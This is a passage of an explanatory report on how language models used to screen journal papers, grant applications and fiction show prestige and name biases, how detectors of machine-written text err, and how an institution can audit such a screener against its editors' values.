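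Affiliation with the less prestigious universities lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, but had no significant effect on desk rejections. The reviewer recommended rejection for 7.2% of papers instead of 6.7%, a barely statistically significant difference. Gender and race changed each outcome by little or nothing on average. However, women's rate of recommended rejection relative to men's was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. This difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

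The study has enough responses to detect tiny effects, but all the responses concern the same ten papers. Those papers had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline submissions. Even a small effect can matter when a model gives most submissions nearly the same score, as Gemma did with the UK grant applications.

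### Whether newer models do the same

These three experiments mostly used small models that are now about two years old, and the evidence on later ones is patchy. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) tested how models score candidates for scholarships, grants, loans and jobs. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored otherwise identical candidates 0.30 points higher out of ten when they came from MIT rather than the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. The origin of the candidate's name made no significant difference.

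A newer test found almost no effect of institutional prestige, but it offers limited reassurance. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models score 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. One gave average scores of 7.43 to anonymous papers, 7.44 to those from prestigious institutions and 7.38 to those from obscure ones, and the other's scores differed just as little. But both models also gave about the same scores to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected as to those they had clearly accepted, so the models had little opportunity to show favouritism. The obscure institutions were also fictitious, so the models could not have learned anything about their reputations.

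The most recent models still react to names. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four short documents, changing only the filename. On average, "Document_from_Chen" scored at most 0.05 points out of ten below "Document_from_Sergey". The effect was larger for individual documents, and its direction varied. Gemini scored an economics exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen's name and a book extract 0.35 points lower. A name can therefore affect a particular author's score even when the average effect is close to zero. Popov did not test famous authors or universities, so it is unclear whether these models share the older models' preference for prestige.

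The direction of a bias can also depend on the model and the task. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. Three large commercial models favoured requesters from the Global South, mainly those from poorer countries, while two small open models favoured the Global North. Because the models differed, an institution can't infer how its own model behaves from tests of another. Sharing an article is also very different from judging one, so the study doesn't show that the large models would favour papers from poorer countries.

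### How human reviewers compare

Human reviewers can be far more susceptible to fame. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and others with a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior researcher. The experimenters invited 3,300 potential reviewers and varied which author's name, if any, they saw. When reviewers saw the laureate's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw the junior researcher's.

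The laureate's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, many times the effect of prestige in Howell's study. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a Nobel Prize is a stronger signal than a job at Harvard, and the finance paper was still a draft. The reviewers were also harsher on the paper when it carried an unknown name than when it carried no name, whereas the models in the economics study treated papers with invented names much like anonymous papers.

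Other evidence of human bias is mixed. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' names reduced acceptance rates for those from highly ranked universities. Wennerås and Wold found a severe penalty for women in the Swedish fellowship data, but a more recent analysis of 145 journals, also cited by Howell and colleagues, found no systematic disadvantage for them.

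Models therefore seem to favor prestige, as humans do, though probably by less than in the human experiment that found the largest effect. To learn which is more biased, researchers would have to show a model and the people it assists the same papers under the same swapped names. Howell and colleagues recommend this as the next step.

The effect on decisions also depends on how the editor uses the score. An editor who favours famous authors may count their fame twice if the model has also seen their names. If the model sees an anonymous paper, the editor gets at least one opinion that the name did not influence, but the editor's own preference remains. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' mathematical model of desk rejection, a strong score on the anonymous text can save a good paper by an unknown author, but the editor still gives prominent authors a bonus.

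### What hiding names fixes and what it leaves

Removing names works better than telling a model to disregard them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women among candidates for jobs in Japan, even when told to ignore names and gender. A journal can also check exactly what text a model receives, whereas a human reviewer may have already heard the author present the work at a conference.

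Models can sometimes recognise authors as well. GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell's study without internet access. The published versions had appeared after its training ended, but the papers' titles and authors had already circulated in preprints and news coverage. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone. A journal could hide the title, but it can hardly rewrite the abstract it is judging. If the model can search the web, it may find the preprint. Turning off search prevents this but makes it harder for the model to check whether the work is new.

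References create a similar dilemma. Alharbi removed the reference lists and acknowledgements because authors often cite their own papers and thank their own institutions. But without the references, a reviewer cannot properly check whether a paper credits earlier work. One solution is to have a model check the references in a separate run, without giving a score. The editor should also replace the filename and remove hidden document data, since Popov's results show that even a filename can affect a score.

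Other clues are part of the work itself. A study of clinics in rural Malawi suggests where its authors work, and a small experiment suggests a limited budget. Language can be a clue too. In *Style over Substance?*, models gave similar scores to native-like and non-native-like versions of a paper, but they praised the presentation of the native-like versions somewhat more often and criticised it less. An editor who reads the comments may therefore still get a worse impression of a non-native author.

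Grant applications are harder to anonymise than papers because funders have to judge whether the team can do the project. A funder could have a model assess the research question without the applicants' details and have human reviewers assess the team. This would stop a famous name from raising the score for the idea, but the funder would still have to decide how much the team's record should count.

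### Original work and research that isn't ready

An identity swap works because researchers can change a name without changing the paper. They can't make a paper more original and keep everything else the same, so the evidence on how models treat novelty is much weaker. Famous papers that editors once rejected don't make a good test either, because a model has probably learned from its training that they are important.

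Some evidence suggests that language models may undervalue unconventional ideas. *Justice in Judgment* cites one study in which models gave more weight to technical soundness than to novelty, and another suggesting that they may penalise innovative work. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores for correctness helped to predict publication, while its scores for originality did not.

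However, models don't ignore originality altogether. In a separate experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, the models' scores for originality and impact were among the strongest predictors of whether they rated an economics paper as suitable for a top journal. Some of the models also tended to give higher originality scores to papers from higher-ranked journals. But this shows only that the models' scores reflect the kind of originality that leading journals already accept, not how the models would treat good papers that those journals rejected.

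Some people hope models could correct for the caution of human reviewers. Elephant in the Lab's *AI as a tool to counteract anti-innovative scientific systems* argues that well-designed evaluation with AI could identify risky but promising research and counteract the biases of established disciplines. This is plausible for interdisciplinary work, since a model can draw on knowledge of both fields, while a human reviewer may know only one. However, a model may still underrate a combination that neither field has rewarded before.

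Research can also be original and important without being ready to compete for a grant. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two projects on AI-driven news systems. One concerns a language with few speakers and has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news industry. The other concerns English and already has data and preliminary results. A panel can reasonably judge the second project more feasible, but if panels keep judging this way, the lack of earlier research on the smaller language will keep it poorly studied.

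Trattner and LaRosa argue that AI could make this worse indirectly. When anyone can produce a polished proposal, panels may rely more on preliminary data and past achievements, which partly reflect earlier funding. They cite a Dutch study of early-career applicants with almost identical review scores. Over the next eight years, those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly missed one. Part of the gap arose because the unsuccessful applicants were less likely to apply again. The study did not find that research achievements enabled by the first grant explained the advantage.

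Their argument concerns human panels as much as models, and they do not show that models favour readiness more than people do. But a model could easily learn the same preference, especially if a funder trains it on past winners, as the "la Caixa" Foundation did. In *Justice in Judgment*, one of Gemini's reviews listed an author's affiliation with the University of Lagos as a concern because it suggested "potential resource constraints". In the study by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, a publication in *Nature* instead of a little-known journal raised a candidate's score by 1.9 points out of ten, while a prestigious university raised it by 0.3. A *Nature* paper is some evidence of ability, but producing one often also takes money, equipment and experienced colleagues.

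Funders should still consider readiness, because some projects can't succeed. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty the work would resolve. In their example, a grant could pay for a missing dataset. A funder that screens with a language model would need to keep these applications out of its ordinary ranking, where the lack of preliminary data would count against them.

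### The same mistake at every institution

A bias does more harm when many institutions share it. Suppose 1,000 authors each write a good but unusual paper and are willing to try four journals, and each journal wrongly desk-rejects 30% of such papers. If the journals err independently, about eight papers are rejected by all four (0.3⁴ × 1,000). If all four use the same model and it always gives the same verdict, 300 are. In both cases, a check of the papers submitted first to any one journal would find a 30% error rate, so no editor could detect the problem from the journal's own records.

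Real cases would fall between these extremes. Human editors share fashions and prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent. Journals that use the same model may give it different instructions, and its scores vary from run to run. The variation between runs mainly helps papers near the cut-off. In Popov's experiment, 95% of GPT-6.1 Sol's scores for the same document and filename fell within about 0.3 points of their average, so a document that it rated a full point below a cut-off would almost never pass.

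According to Popov, leading economics journals adopted the same commercial system, Refine.ink, in 2026 to check the technical quality of manuscripts before publication. This is less risky than using it for desk rejection, but a type of error the system tends to miss could get past several journals at once.

Averaging the scores of several models, as Popov suggests, should reduce biases that point in different directions, like many of the filename effects, but it would not remove a preference that the models share. All nine models in *Justice in Judgment* favoured higher-ranked universities. Sandström and Thelwall also found that models agreed more with one another than with experts.

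This evidence shows that models have similar preferences, but none of these studies tracked papers across institutions to see whether the same ones were rejected everywhere. Funders or journals could test this by running their screeners on the same past submissions and counting how many good ones every screener would have rejected. Meanwhile, an institution that has people read its model's rejections also protects authors whom the same model has already rejected elsewhere.

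## Literary magazines, book publishers and the filtering of machine-written text

Science-fiction magazines were among the first publishers to receive large numbers of machine-written submissions. *Clarkesworld*, an online magazine that pays 12 cents a word, normally received about 1,100 stories a month. When it closed to submissions on 20 February 2023, it had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to GPB's *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions*. Monthly submissions to *Asimov's Science Fiction* rose from about 700 to 1,088 in early 2023, according to the Chicago Review of Books (2024).

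Neil Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*, could recognise machine-written stories but received too many to keep up with. Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023) reports that he looked for certain traits in the document, the writing and the way the story was submitted. He would not charge for submissions because a fee would shut out too many legitimate authors. He also considered none of the available detection tools reliable enough, according to Fast Company (2023).

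An editor's own methods can also harm honest writers. In a blog post quoted by SCIFI.radio, Clarke warned that some of the patterns, such as regional trends, could cast suspicion on legitimate authors. If many machine-written stories come from one country, a filter that uses the author's location will also catch the honest writers who live there. Clarke counted only the submissions that led to bans. He suspected that some other rejected stories were machine-written too, and that the magazine had either missed the signs or been too cautious to ban the author.

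*Clarkesworld* later reopened, and in 2024 Clarke was still considering every submission. The magazine now says it can adequately separate human stories from machine-written ones, but Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* that nobody knows how long its method will work.

Some competitions allow entrants to use AI, so they don't have to screen for it. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award received 2,107 entries for its 2026 prizes, and the organisers counted 491 as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. One apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, while another had ChatGPT produce initial material and then rewrote it extensively. A magazine that bans AI has to decide whether its ban covers both kinds of use.

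### How detectors work

A detector of machine-written text gives an editor only a verdict and a score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, while a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage. The editor therefore can't check the reasons for the detector's verdict, and an accused author has nothing specific to answer.

Many early detectors measure a text's perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to a language model. The detector averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the words, reverses the sign and takes the exponential. If every word had a probability of 1 in 5, the perplexity would be 5, and if each had a probability of 1 in 50, it would be 50. Low perplexity suggests machine writing, because models tend to generate words to which they assign high probabilities.

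Other detectors are classifiers, which learn from many labelled examples to tell the two kinds of text apart. The best-known commercial products use different methods, according to the research group Epoch AI. GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much it varies across the text. Pangram uses a classifier that does not measure perplexity, and its maker reduces errors by repeatedly training it on human texts that are hard for it to classify.

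Anyone using a detector must choose the score above which a text counts as machine-written. A higher threshold produces fewer false accusations but misses more machine-written text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide what share of human texts it is willing to flag wrongly, such as 0.5%. It can then set each detector's threshold to meet that limit and choose the detector that catches the most machine-written text.

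### Error rates on fiction

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages were by established authors and predated ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the others, either from a short prompt or in imitation of a particular author, given five of that author's passages.

| Type of error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
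|---|---|---|---|
| Human fiction wrongly flagged | 0 of 165 | 0 of 165 | 16 of 165 |
| Machine fiction missed, short prompt | 0 of 99 | 1 of 99 | 1 of 99 |
| Machine fiction missed, imitating an author | 1 of 99 | 2 of 99 | 5 of 99 |
| Machine scientific text missed, imitating an author | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

The detectors Epoch AI tested caught nearly all the machine-written fiction, even when it imitated a real author, but missed about a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing. The same product therefore gives a journal much less protection than it gives a fiction magazine. Epoch AI did not test whether editing by hand or paraphrasing software would hide machine-written text.

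A detector could make no errors in 165 passages and still sometimes flag human writing by mistake. If its true rate of false flags were 1.8%, it would have about a 5% chance of a perfect result. But larger samples also favour Pangram. Jabarian and Imas found no false flags among 1,000 excerpts from novels, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports two among 20,100 older web pages.

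Originality.ai's false positive rate depends heavily on the test conditions. It wrongly flagged about 10% of the human fiction in Epoch AI's test, but only 0.25% of the novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's. Epoch AI used the detector's default setting, while Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that worked best on the passages they were testing. Their excerpts were also from novels published before 2000, which may be easier to recognise as human than contemporary stories. A magazine would get a more relevant error rate by testing a detector on its own older submissions at the setting it plans to use.

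Leading detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. An editor who acts only when two detectors agree will probably accuse fewer honest writers but will miss more machine-written stories.

### Why a low error rate can still produce many false accusations

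Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 stories, and language models wrote 50 of them. Its detector catches 90% of the machine-written stories and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It flags 45 machine-written stories and 19 of the 950 human ones, so about 30% of its 64 flags are wrong, even though it correctly clears 98% of the human stories.

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many submissions are machine-written and how often the detector flags human work. In the weeks before *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions, when 500 of its 1,200 stories were machine-written, the same detector would have correctly flagged 450 stories and wrongly flagged 14, so 3% of its flags would have been wrong. If models had written just 10 of 1,000 stories, about 20 of the 29 flags would be wrong. If the number of machine-written stories were the original 50 and the false-flag rate were 0.1%, about one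 flag in 46 would be wrong.

The risk of a false flag also grows for writers who submit often. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written stories and its errors are independent, a writer who sends out 20 stories a year has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. The errors may not be independent, however, because a detector that misclassifies a writer's style may flag that writer repeatedly. False flags matter most at magazines that ban people whose stories they consider machine-written, as *Clarkesworld* does.

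University admissions show how a detector's errors accumulate when each applicant submits several texts. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to a US master's programme that required five essays. Pangram classified 1.4% of the essays from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, as wholly or partly machine-written, which would have put 6.3% of the applicants under suspicion. If the programme had acted only on essays that Pangram called fully machine-written, it would have wrongly suspected 0.2% of applicants.

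A flag does much less harm if it only prompts an editor to read the story. Machine-written fiction often has faults that an editor can recognise without a detector. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes how researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind studied more than 50,000 machine-written stories. These stories tended to over-explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while human stories were more morally ambiguous and handled time in more complex ways. An editor can reject a story for such faults without deciding who wrote it.

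### Writers who learned English as a second language

The best-known evidence of bias in detectors dates from 2023. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) describes a test of seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same tools wrongly flagged only 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026).

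Liang and colleagues found that the TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had especially low perplexity. A writer with a limited vocabulary tends to choose common words, which a language model finds predictable. Al Ali and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Czech, where non-native writers' grammatical mistakes made their essays less predictable and outweighed the effect of a smaller vocabulary. They found no systematic bias against non-native writers in any of the three types of detector they tested.

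Leading commercial detectors now seem much fairer in English too. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero was more likely to wrongly flag international applicants or those who had to take an English test. In each year before ChatGPT's release, no more than 1.4% of applicants had at least one essay that it labelled as machine-written with high confidence. They were applying to a competitive master's programme, so they probably wrote better English than many people who take TOEFL.

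Some free detectors remain unusable. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and found false-flag rates ranging from 0% to 100%. After human editors improved the English in the same manuscripts, one detector's false-flag rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Professional editing could therefore make an author more or less suspect, depending on which detector the publisher uses.

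Detectors are also weaker on short texts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports Turnitin's statement that its detector made more errors on non-native writing only in texts of fewer than 300 words. Many poems and very short stories are that short. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for a model's, but this evidence is much weaker than the tests on non-native writers.

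Writers who use a model only to correct their grammar also risk having their work flagged as machine-written. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), a model made extremely minor edits to human texts, after which Pangram flagged 43% of them as machine-written and GPTZero flagged 65%. Pangram was more lenient in a later test, reported in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), where it classified 74.7% of AI-polished human reviews as human, compared with 10.5% for GPTZero. The two tests used different texts, so they don't show how much Pangram has changed. But a magazine that allows help with grammar can't rely on a detector to tell that help from a machine-written story.

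### Accusations against prizewinning authors

In 2026, three literary prizes had to decide what to do when people accused an author of using AI. The first case involved Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", which won the Caribbean regional award in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to *Stylometric Summer?* by the blogger anotherpanacea (2026), a critic posted a Pangram report that rated the story 100% AI-generated. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI. The story then won the overall prize in June (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026).

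In September, the organisers of the Goncourt, France's top literary prize, removed a best-selling novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thelyson Orelien from their longlist after online accusations of AI use. They said they wanted to protect the integrity of a prize that promotes literature by humans, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. Orelien denied using AI, called the campaign racially motivated and promised to produce a file proving he wrote the novel. Even a convincing file may come too late for the novel to win.

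The 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing went to "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza. *The Atlantic* then reported that Pangram had classified the whole story as AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem, according to Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*. The prize's organisers investigated the allegation before acting on it.

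A statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page describes a month-long review. The organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story. An independent forensic investigator examined the hidden data in the author's drafts, four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that Kundizeza had used generative AI, and the award stood.

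Pangram's low error rates in tests do not settle such cases. The human-written fiction in Epoch AI's test came from only 33 well-known authors, and the tests give no separate error rates for Caribbean or Zimbabwean fiction. Drafts are better evidence because they show how a particular story developed. They are not conclusive, since a file's editing history doesn't show where each sentence came from, but an interviewer can ask the author to explain specific changes.

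Choosing which authors to check can also create unfairness. Mutsaka reports that the Caine case led some people to ask whether accusers were unfairly targeting Black authors. If a detector has the same error rate for every group of writers, but critics run it ten times as often on stories by one group, that group will receive about ten times as many false accusations. Prize organizers can avoid this by checking every shortlisted work the same way before announcing a winner.

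For 2027, the Caine Prize will require declarations about AI use for every submitted story and from every shortlisted writer. It will also give judges guidance on raising concerns and publish its procedure for reviewing them. A declaration gives the prize a clear statement to hold an author to, though it won't stop a dishonest one.

### NIH's refusal of applications developed by AI

NIH has one of the broadest filters for machine-written text among research funders. Since 25 September 2025, it has refused to consider applications if AI has "substantially developed" the whole or any section. NIH (2025) expects applicants to propose their own original ideas and says it will use the latest detection technology. If NIH finds after making an award that AI developed the application, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant.

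In later guidance, NIH (2026) still allows applicants to use AI for editing and polishing, provided they follow the relevant policies, and advises them to describe how they used it. Neither document defines "substantially", so the limit on AI use remains vague.

A detector examines wording, so it is also poorly suited to enforcing a rule about original ideas. Suppose one scientist develops an idea over five years and has a model turn 20 pages of notes into an application. Another asks a model for an idea and then writes the application without help. A detector is more likely to flag the first application, although the second has the weaker claim to originality. To tell these cases apart, NIH would need to ask applicants about their ideas and perhaps see earlier notes.

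Even rare errors matter when there are so many applications. If NIH ran a detector on the 35,000 applications in its January 2027 round and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, 35 research teams would face a false accusation. Checking each section separately would raise that number, as it did with the admissions essays. NIH's notice does not give an error rate for its technology or describe how to appeal.

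NIH's limit of six applications a year per lead researcher is much easier to enforce, because the agency only has to count applications. NIH introduced the limit in the same notice, after finding that AI had enabled some researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. The limit stops mass submission whether a person or a model writes the applications.

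The US National Science Foundation (NSF) defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, whether or not the researcher uses AI to commit them. NIH's 2026 guidance quotes this definition. An investigator can look for an invented reference or a copied paragraph without knowing who wrote the rest of the application.

*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined confidential proposals, both funded and unfunded, from two large US universities, with requested start dates from 2023 to 2025. Greater AI use was associated with a higher chance of funding at NIH, even among applications from the same researcher, but not at NSF. This suggests that NIH's rule, which took effect near the end of this period, could exclude some applications that its reviewers would have funded. It does not prove that AI improved the applications, since researchers may have used it more on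 those they prepared most carefully.

### Ranking book manuscripts

A book publisher or literary agent could also use a model to rank manuscripts, whether or not a machine wrote them. They would first have to decide whether the score should predict literary quality, sales or fit with the publisher's list. A model that ranks manuscripts well for one purpose may be useless for another, since an excellent experimental novel could be wrong for a publisher of crime fiction.

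Sales are especially hard to predict from past data. Only published books have sales figures, so a model learns nothing directly about rejected manuscripts. Sales also depend on the cover, the author's fame and the marketing budget. A model trained on sales figures may partly learn which kinds of book publishers have chosen to promote, and then recommend more of the same.

To judge quality, a publisher could train a model to imitate its own readers. Isley and colleagues did this with admissions essays. They had a language model score each essay on seven criteria, including grammar, voice and how well the essay answered the question. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, and the researchers used those ratings to weight the criteria. The resulting scores correlated at 0.70 with the officers' average ratings.

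That is much closer agreement than models achieved on UK grant applications, but the researchers seem to have measured it on the same essays they used to set the weights, so it may be lower on new ones. The essays were also no longer than 500 words and answered a set question. A novelist can break the usual rules of clarity on purpose, and the novel's success may depend on an ending 300 pages later. High agreement on admissions essays therefore doesn't show that a model can judge fiction. A publisher should also check whether its model favours over-explained themes and tidy plots, because models have favoured model-written abstracts of scientific papers.

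Beliefs about who wrote a text can also influence its score. The admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were machine-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' measured quality and likely true origin. Authorship labels can affect a model's scores too, so a publisher or prize that collects declarations of AI use should show them only to the staff who enforce its rules.

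## How to audit a screener against an editor's values

Results from published tests of screeners vary with the model, its instructions and the field, so each institution has to test its own screener on its own submissions. It can do this in eight steps. The first two don't involve a model, because editors who see a model's scores before deciding what they want may adjust their preferences to fit the scores.

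### Criteria, weights and the worst errors

The first step is to write down the criteria, how much weight each one gets, and which errors would be worst. An editor may not know whether novelty counts for 30% or 50% of a typical decision, but can usually say which of two papers should go to review. A journal could therefore show each editor 20 pairs of past submissions, with one paper in each pair more original and the other more careful, and work out the weights from the editor's choices.

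The audit also needs to weight errors by how bad the editors think they are. Suppose a journal's editors agree that one false rejection is as bad as sending ten weak papers to reviewers. If p is the probability that the journal's experts would send a paper forward, rejecting it has an expected loss of 10p, and sending it to reviewers has an expected loss of 1 − p. Rejection is better only if 10p is less than 1 − p, which means p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the editors thought a false rejection was twice as bad as that, p would have to be below 1/21, or about 5%. The calculation is crude, but it gives the audit a threshold to test.

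Some errors are too specific for a single number to capture. A journal might decide that its model must never reject a replication study for lack of novelty, and a funder might worry more about a missed ethics problem than a padded budget. The institution should list these errors, because it will later use the list to choose which flaws to plant.

### How SAGE turns criteria into 228 checks

A criterion such as "the budget is reasonable" is too broad to audit, because nobody can tell what a model's score of 3 out of 5 is based on. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a system that makes such scores easier to inspect. They took the assessment guide of a foundation that funds nonprofit projects and divided its eight criteria into 37 subcriteria and then into 228 concrete checks. One check is whether the costs fit the planned activities and the number of people the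 project will serve.

The researchers also specified which parts of an application should contain the evidence for each check. SAGE gives the model those parts, and the model fills in a record with a score, the evidence, its confidence and a recommendation. If an attachment is missing, SAGE flags this to the model, which discourages guessing. SAGE then combines the records into a weighted score for each criterion. In one made-up record, the budget lists staff and materials but does not justify the cost per unit, so the model rates the check as partly supported. A reviewer can verify this quickly and correct that record without rewriting the whole review.

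Varapaev and colleagues tested SAGE on 35 applications. They first compared its scores with 105 reviews that experts had written before SAGE existed. The rank correlation was 0.41, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.29. The foundation's reviewers then assessed the same applications again after reading SAGE's drafts, and kappa rose to 0.58. A simpler system that handled each criterion in a single request had a kappa of 0.33 with these new assessments.

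The 0.58 is a poor guide to SAGE's accuracy, because people who have just read a draft are likely to agree with it. The comparison with the simpler system has the same problem, since the reviewers had read only SAGE's drafts. Varapaev and colleagues acknowledge that reading the drafts may have affected the results. An auditor should rely on the 0.29, though it is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.49).

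Separate scores for each criterion also show how the screener and the experts disagree. For the quality of evidence, kappa was 0.07 but the rank correlation was 0.58. SAGE put the applications in roughly the same order as the experts but used a different part of the scale, and a funder could correct that difference in scale. For logical consistency, the two measures were much closer (0.38 and 0.46).

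Finally, the researchers used a model to compare 1,584 claims in SAGE's drafts with the reviewers' later comments. The comments confirmed 51.2% of the claims, disputed 18.6% and did not address the rest. When the researchers read the disputed cases themselves, they found recurring faults, such as wrong budget arithmetic and too much credit for good intentions. A funder that knows about these faults can tell its reviewers to check for them.

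### Measuring how far the experts agree

The second step is to measure how closely the institution's own experts agree, which sets the standard for the model. Two experts could score each of 100 past submissions. They should not see each other's scores, earlier reviews or any model's output, because shared material raises agreement, as it probably did in SAGE's second round.

If the two experts' scores correlate at 0.5, the 95% confidence interval with 100 submissions runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. With 50 submissions it runs from about 0.26 to 0.68, wide enough that a mediocre model could seem as good as a second expert. The experts should also score each criterion separately. If they agree about soundness but not about novelty, a model's failure to match them on novelty is weak evidence against it.

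The experts should know the subjects about equally well. Thelwall and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers are harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise, so pairing a specialist with a generalist could make the experts seem less consistent than they are.

The institution should also have its usual triage staff judge the same 100 submissions, spending their normal few minutes on each, since the model may be replacing that quick review.

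### The shadow run and UKRI's trial

The third step is a shadow run, like the retrospective trial that UKRI is planning with its Metascience Unit. UKRI's *UK Metascience Unit* page, last updated on 8 October 2026, lists testing AI in grant review among the unit's themes for 2026–28 but gives no results. In Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026), Ben Steyn, the unit's co-head, says that the unit's purpose is "to build evidence – not to set policy" and that its research on AI-driven indicators of quality does not commit UKRI to using them.

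Related work is further along. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reported that UKRI would release data on up to 2,000 proposals so that researchers could study AI in grant review. The study by Thelwall and colleagues was a shadow run. KMi says its researchers and their partners are testing AI in four roles: filtering out weak proposals, serving as a third reviewer, combining reviews, and scoring single criteria. According to The Open University's *Three new UKRI projects strengthen KMi’s leadership in AI for Metascience*, a follow-up project will build a toolkit that lets UKRI explore options such as AI-assisted shortlisting, and will simulate how these options affect rankings and workload.

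The trial is one of eight measures that UKRI announced in September 2026, and three of the others could improve it. UKRI will test triage by its own staff, which would give the model a human comparison. It will try weighting several criteria to balance excellence against each competition's aims, which would give the model explicit weights. It will also let programme directors choose different assessment methods for different competitions, so a model that passes an audit for one competition may need another before it screens applications for the next.

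The remaining four measures are limits on applications where demand is high, larger and longer grants, wider use of distributed peer review, and checks such as interviews for higher-risk awards. Limits can move some screening to universities, which must then choose whose applications to send. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) cites a warning in a UKRI-commissioned review that universities may be less experienced at selection. An audit of UKRI's model would not detect good applications that a university had held back.

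In a shadow run, the institution should finalize the model's instructions using one set of submissions and test them on another, or the results will look better than they should. Suppose a funder tests a model on 400 past applications, of which it funded 80, and the model rejects the lowest-scoring 30%. If the scores were random, the model would reject about 24 of the 80. If it rejects only six, it does much better than chance but still turns away 7.5% of the funded applications, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 16%.

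Results from old applications may not hold for current ones, because the model's training data may include some of the winning projects and applicants write differently now that many use models themselves. The funder should therefore repeat the run on current applications and withhold the scores until people have made their decisions.

### Paired tests of prose, identity and language

A model can match experts' judgments of which papers are good and still reward the wrong changes to a paper. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared two programs that predict whether ICLR will accept a paper. One used word frequencies and features such as length, and the other was a small language model. Their rankings of the original papers correlated at 0.73, but when Yang and Wang rewrote single paragraphs in 198 papers, the programs' rankings of the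 rewrites had a correlation close to zero. The rewrites changed scores very little, so the programs rarely disagreed strongly. Still, two screeners could do equally well in a shadow run and score an author's edits differently, which is why the fourth step is a set of paired tests.

The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest effect the institution wants to detect. If that effect is d and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of s, the test needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d² pairs. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. The table shows the number of pairs for a standard deviation of 1 point.

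| Effect on the score | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
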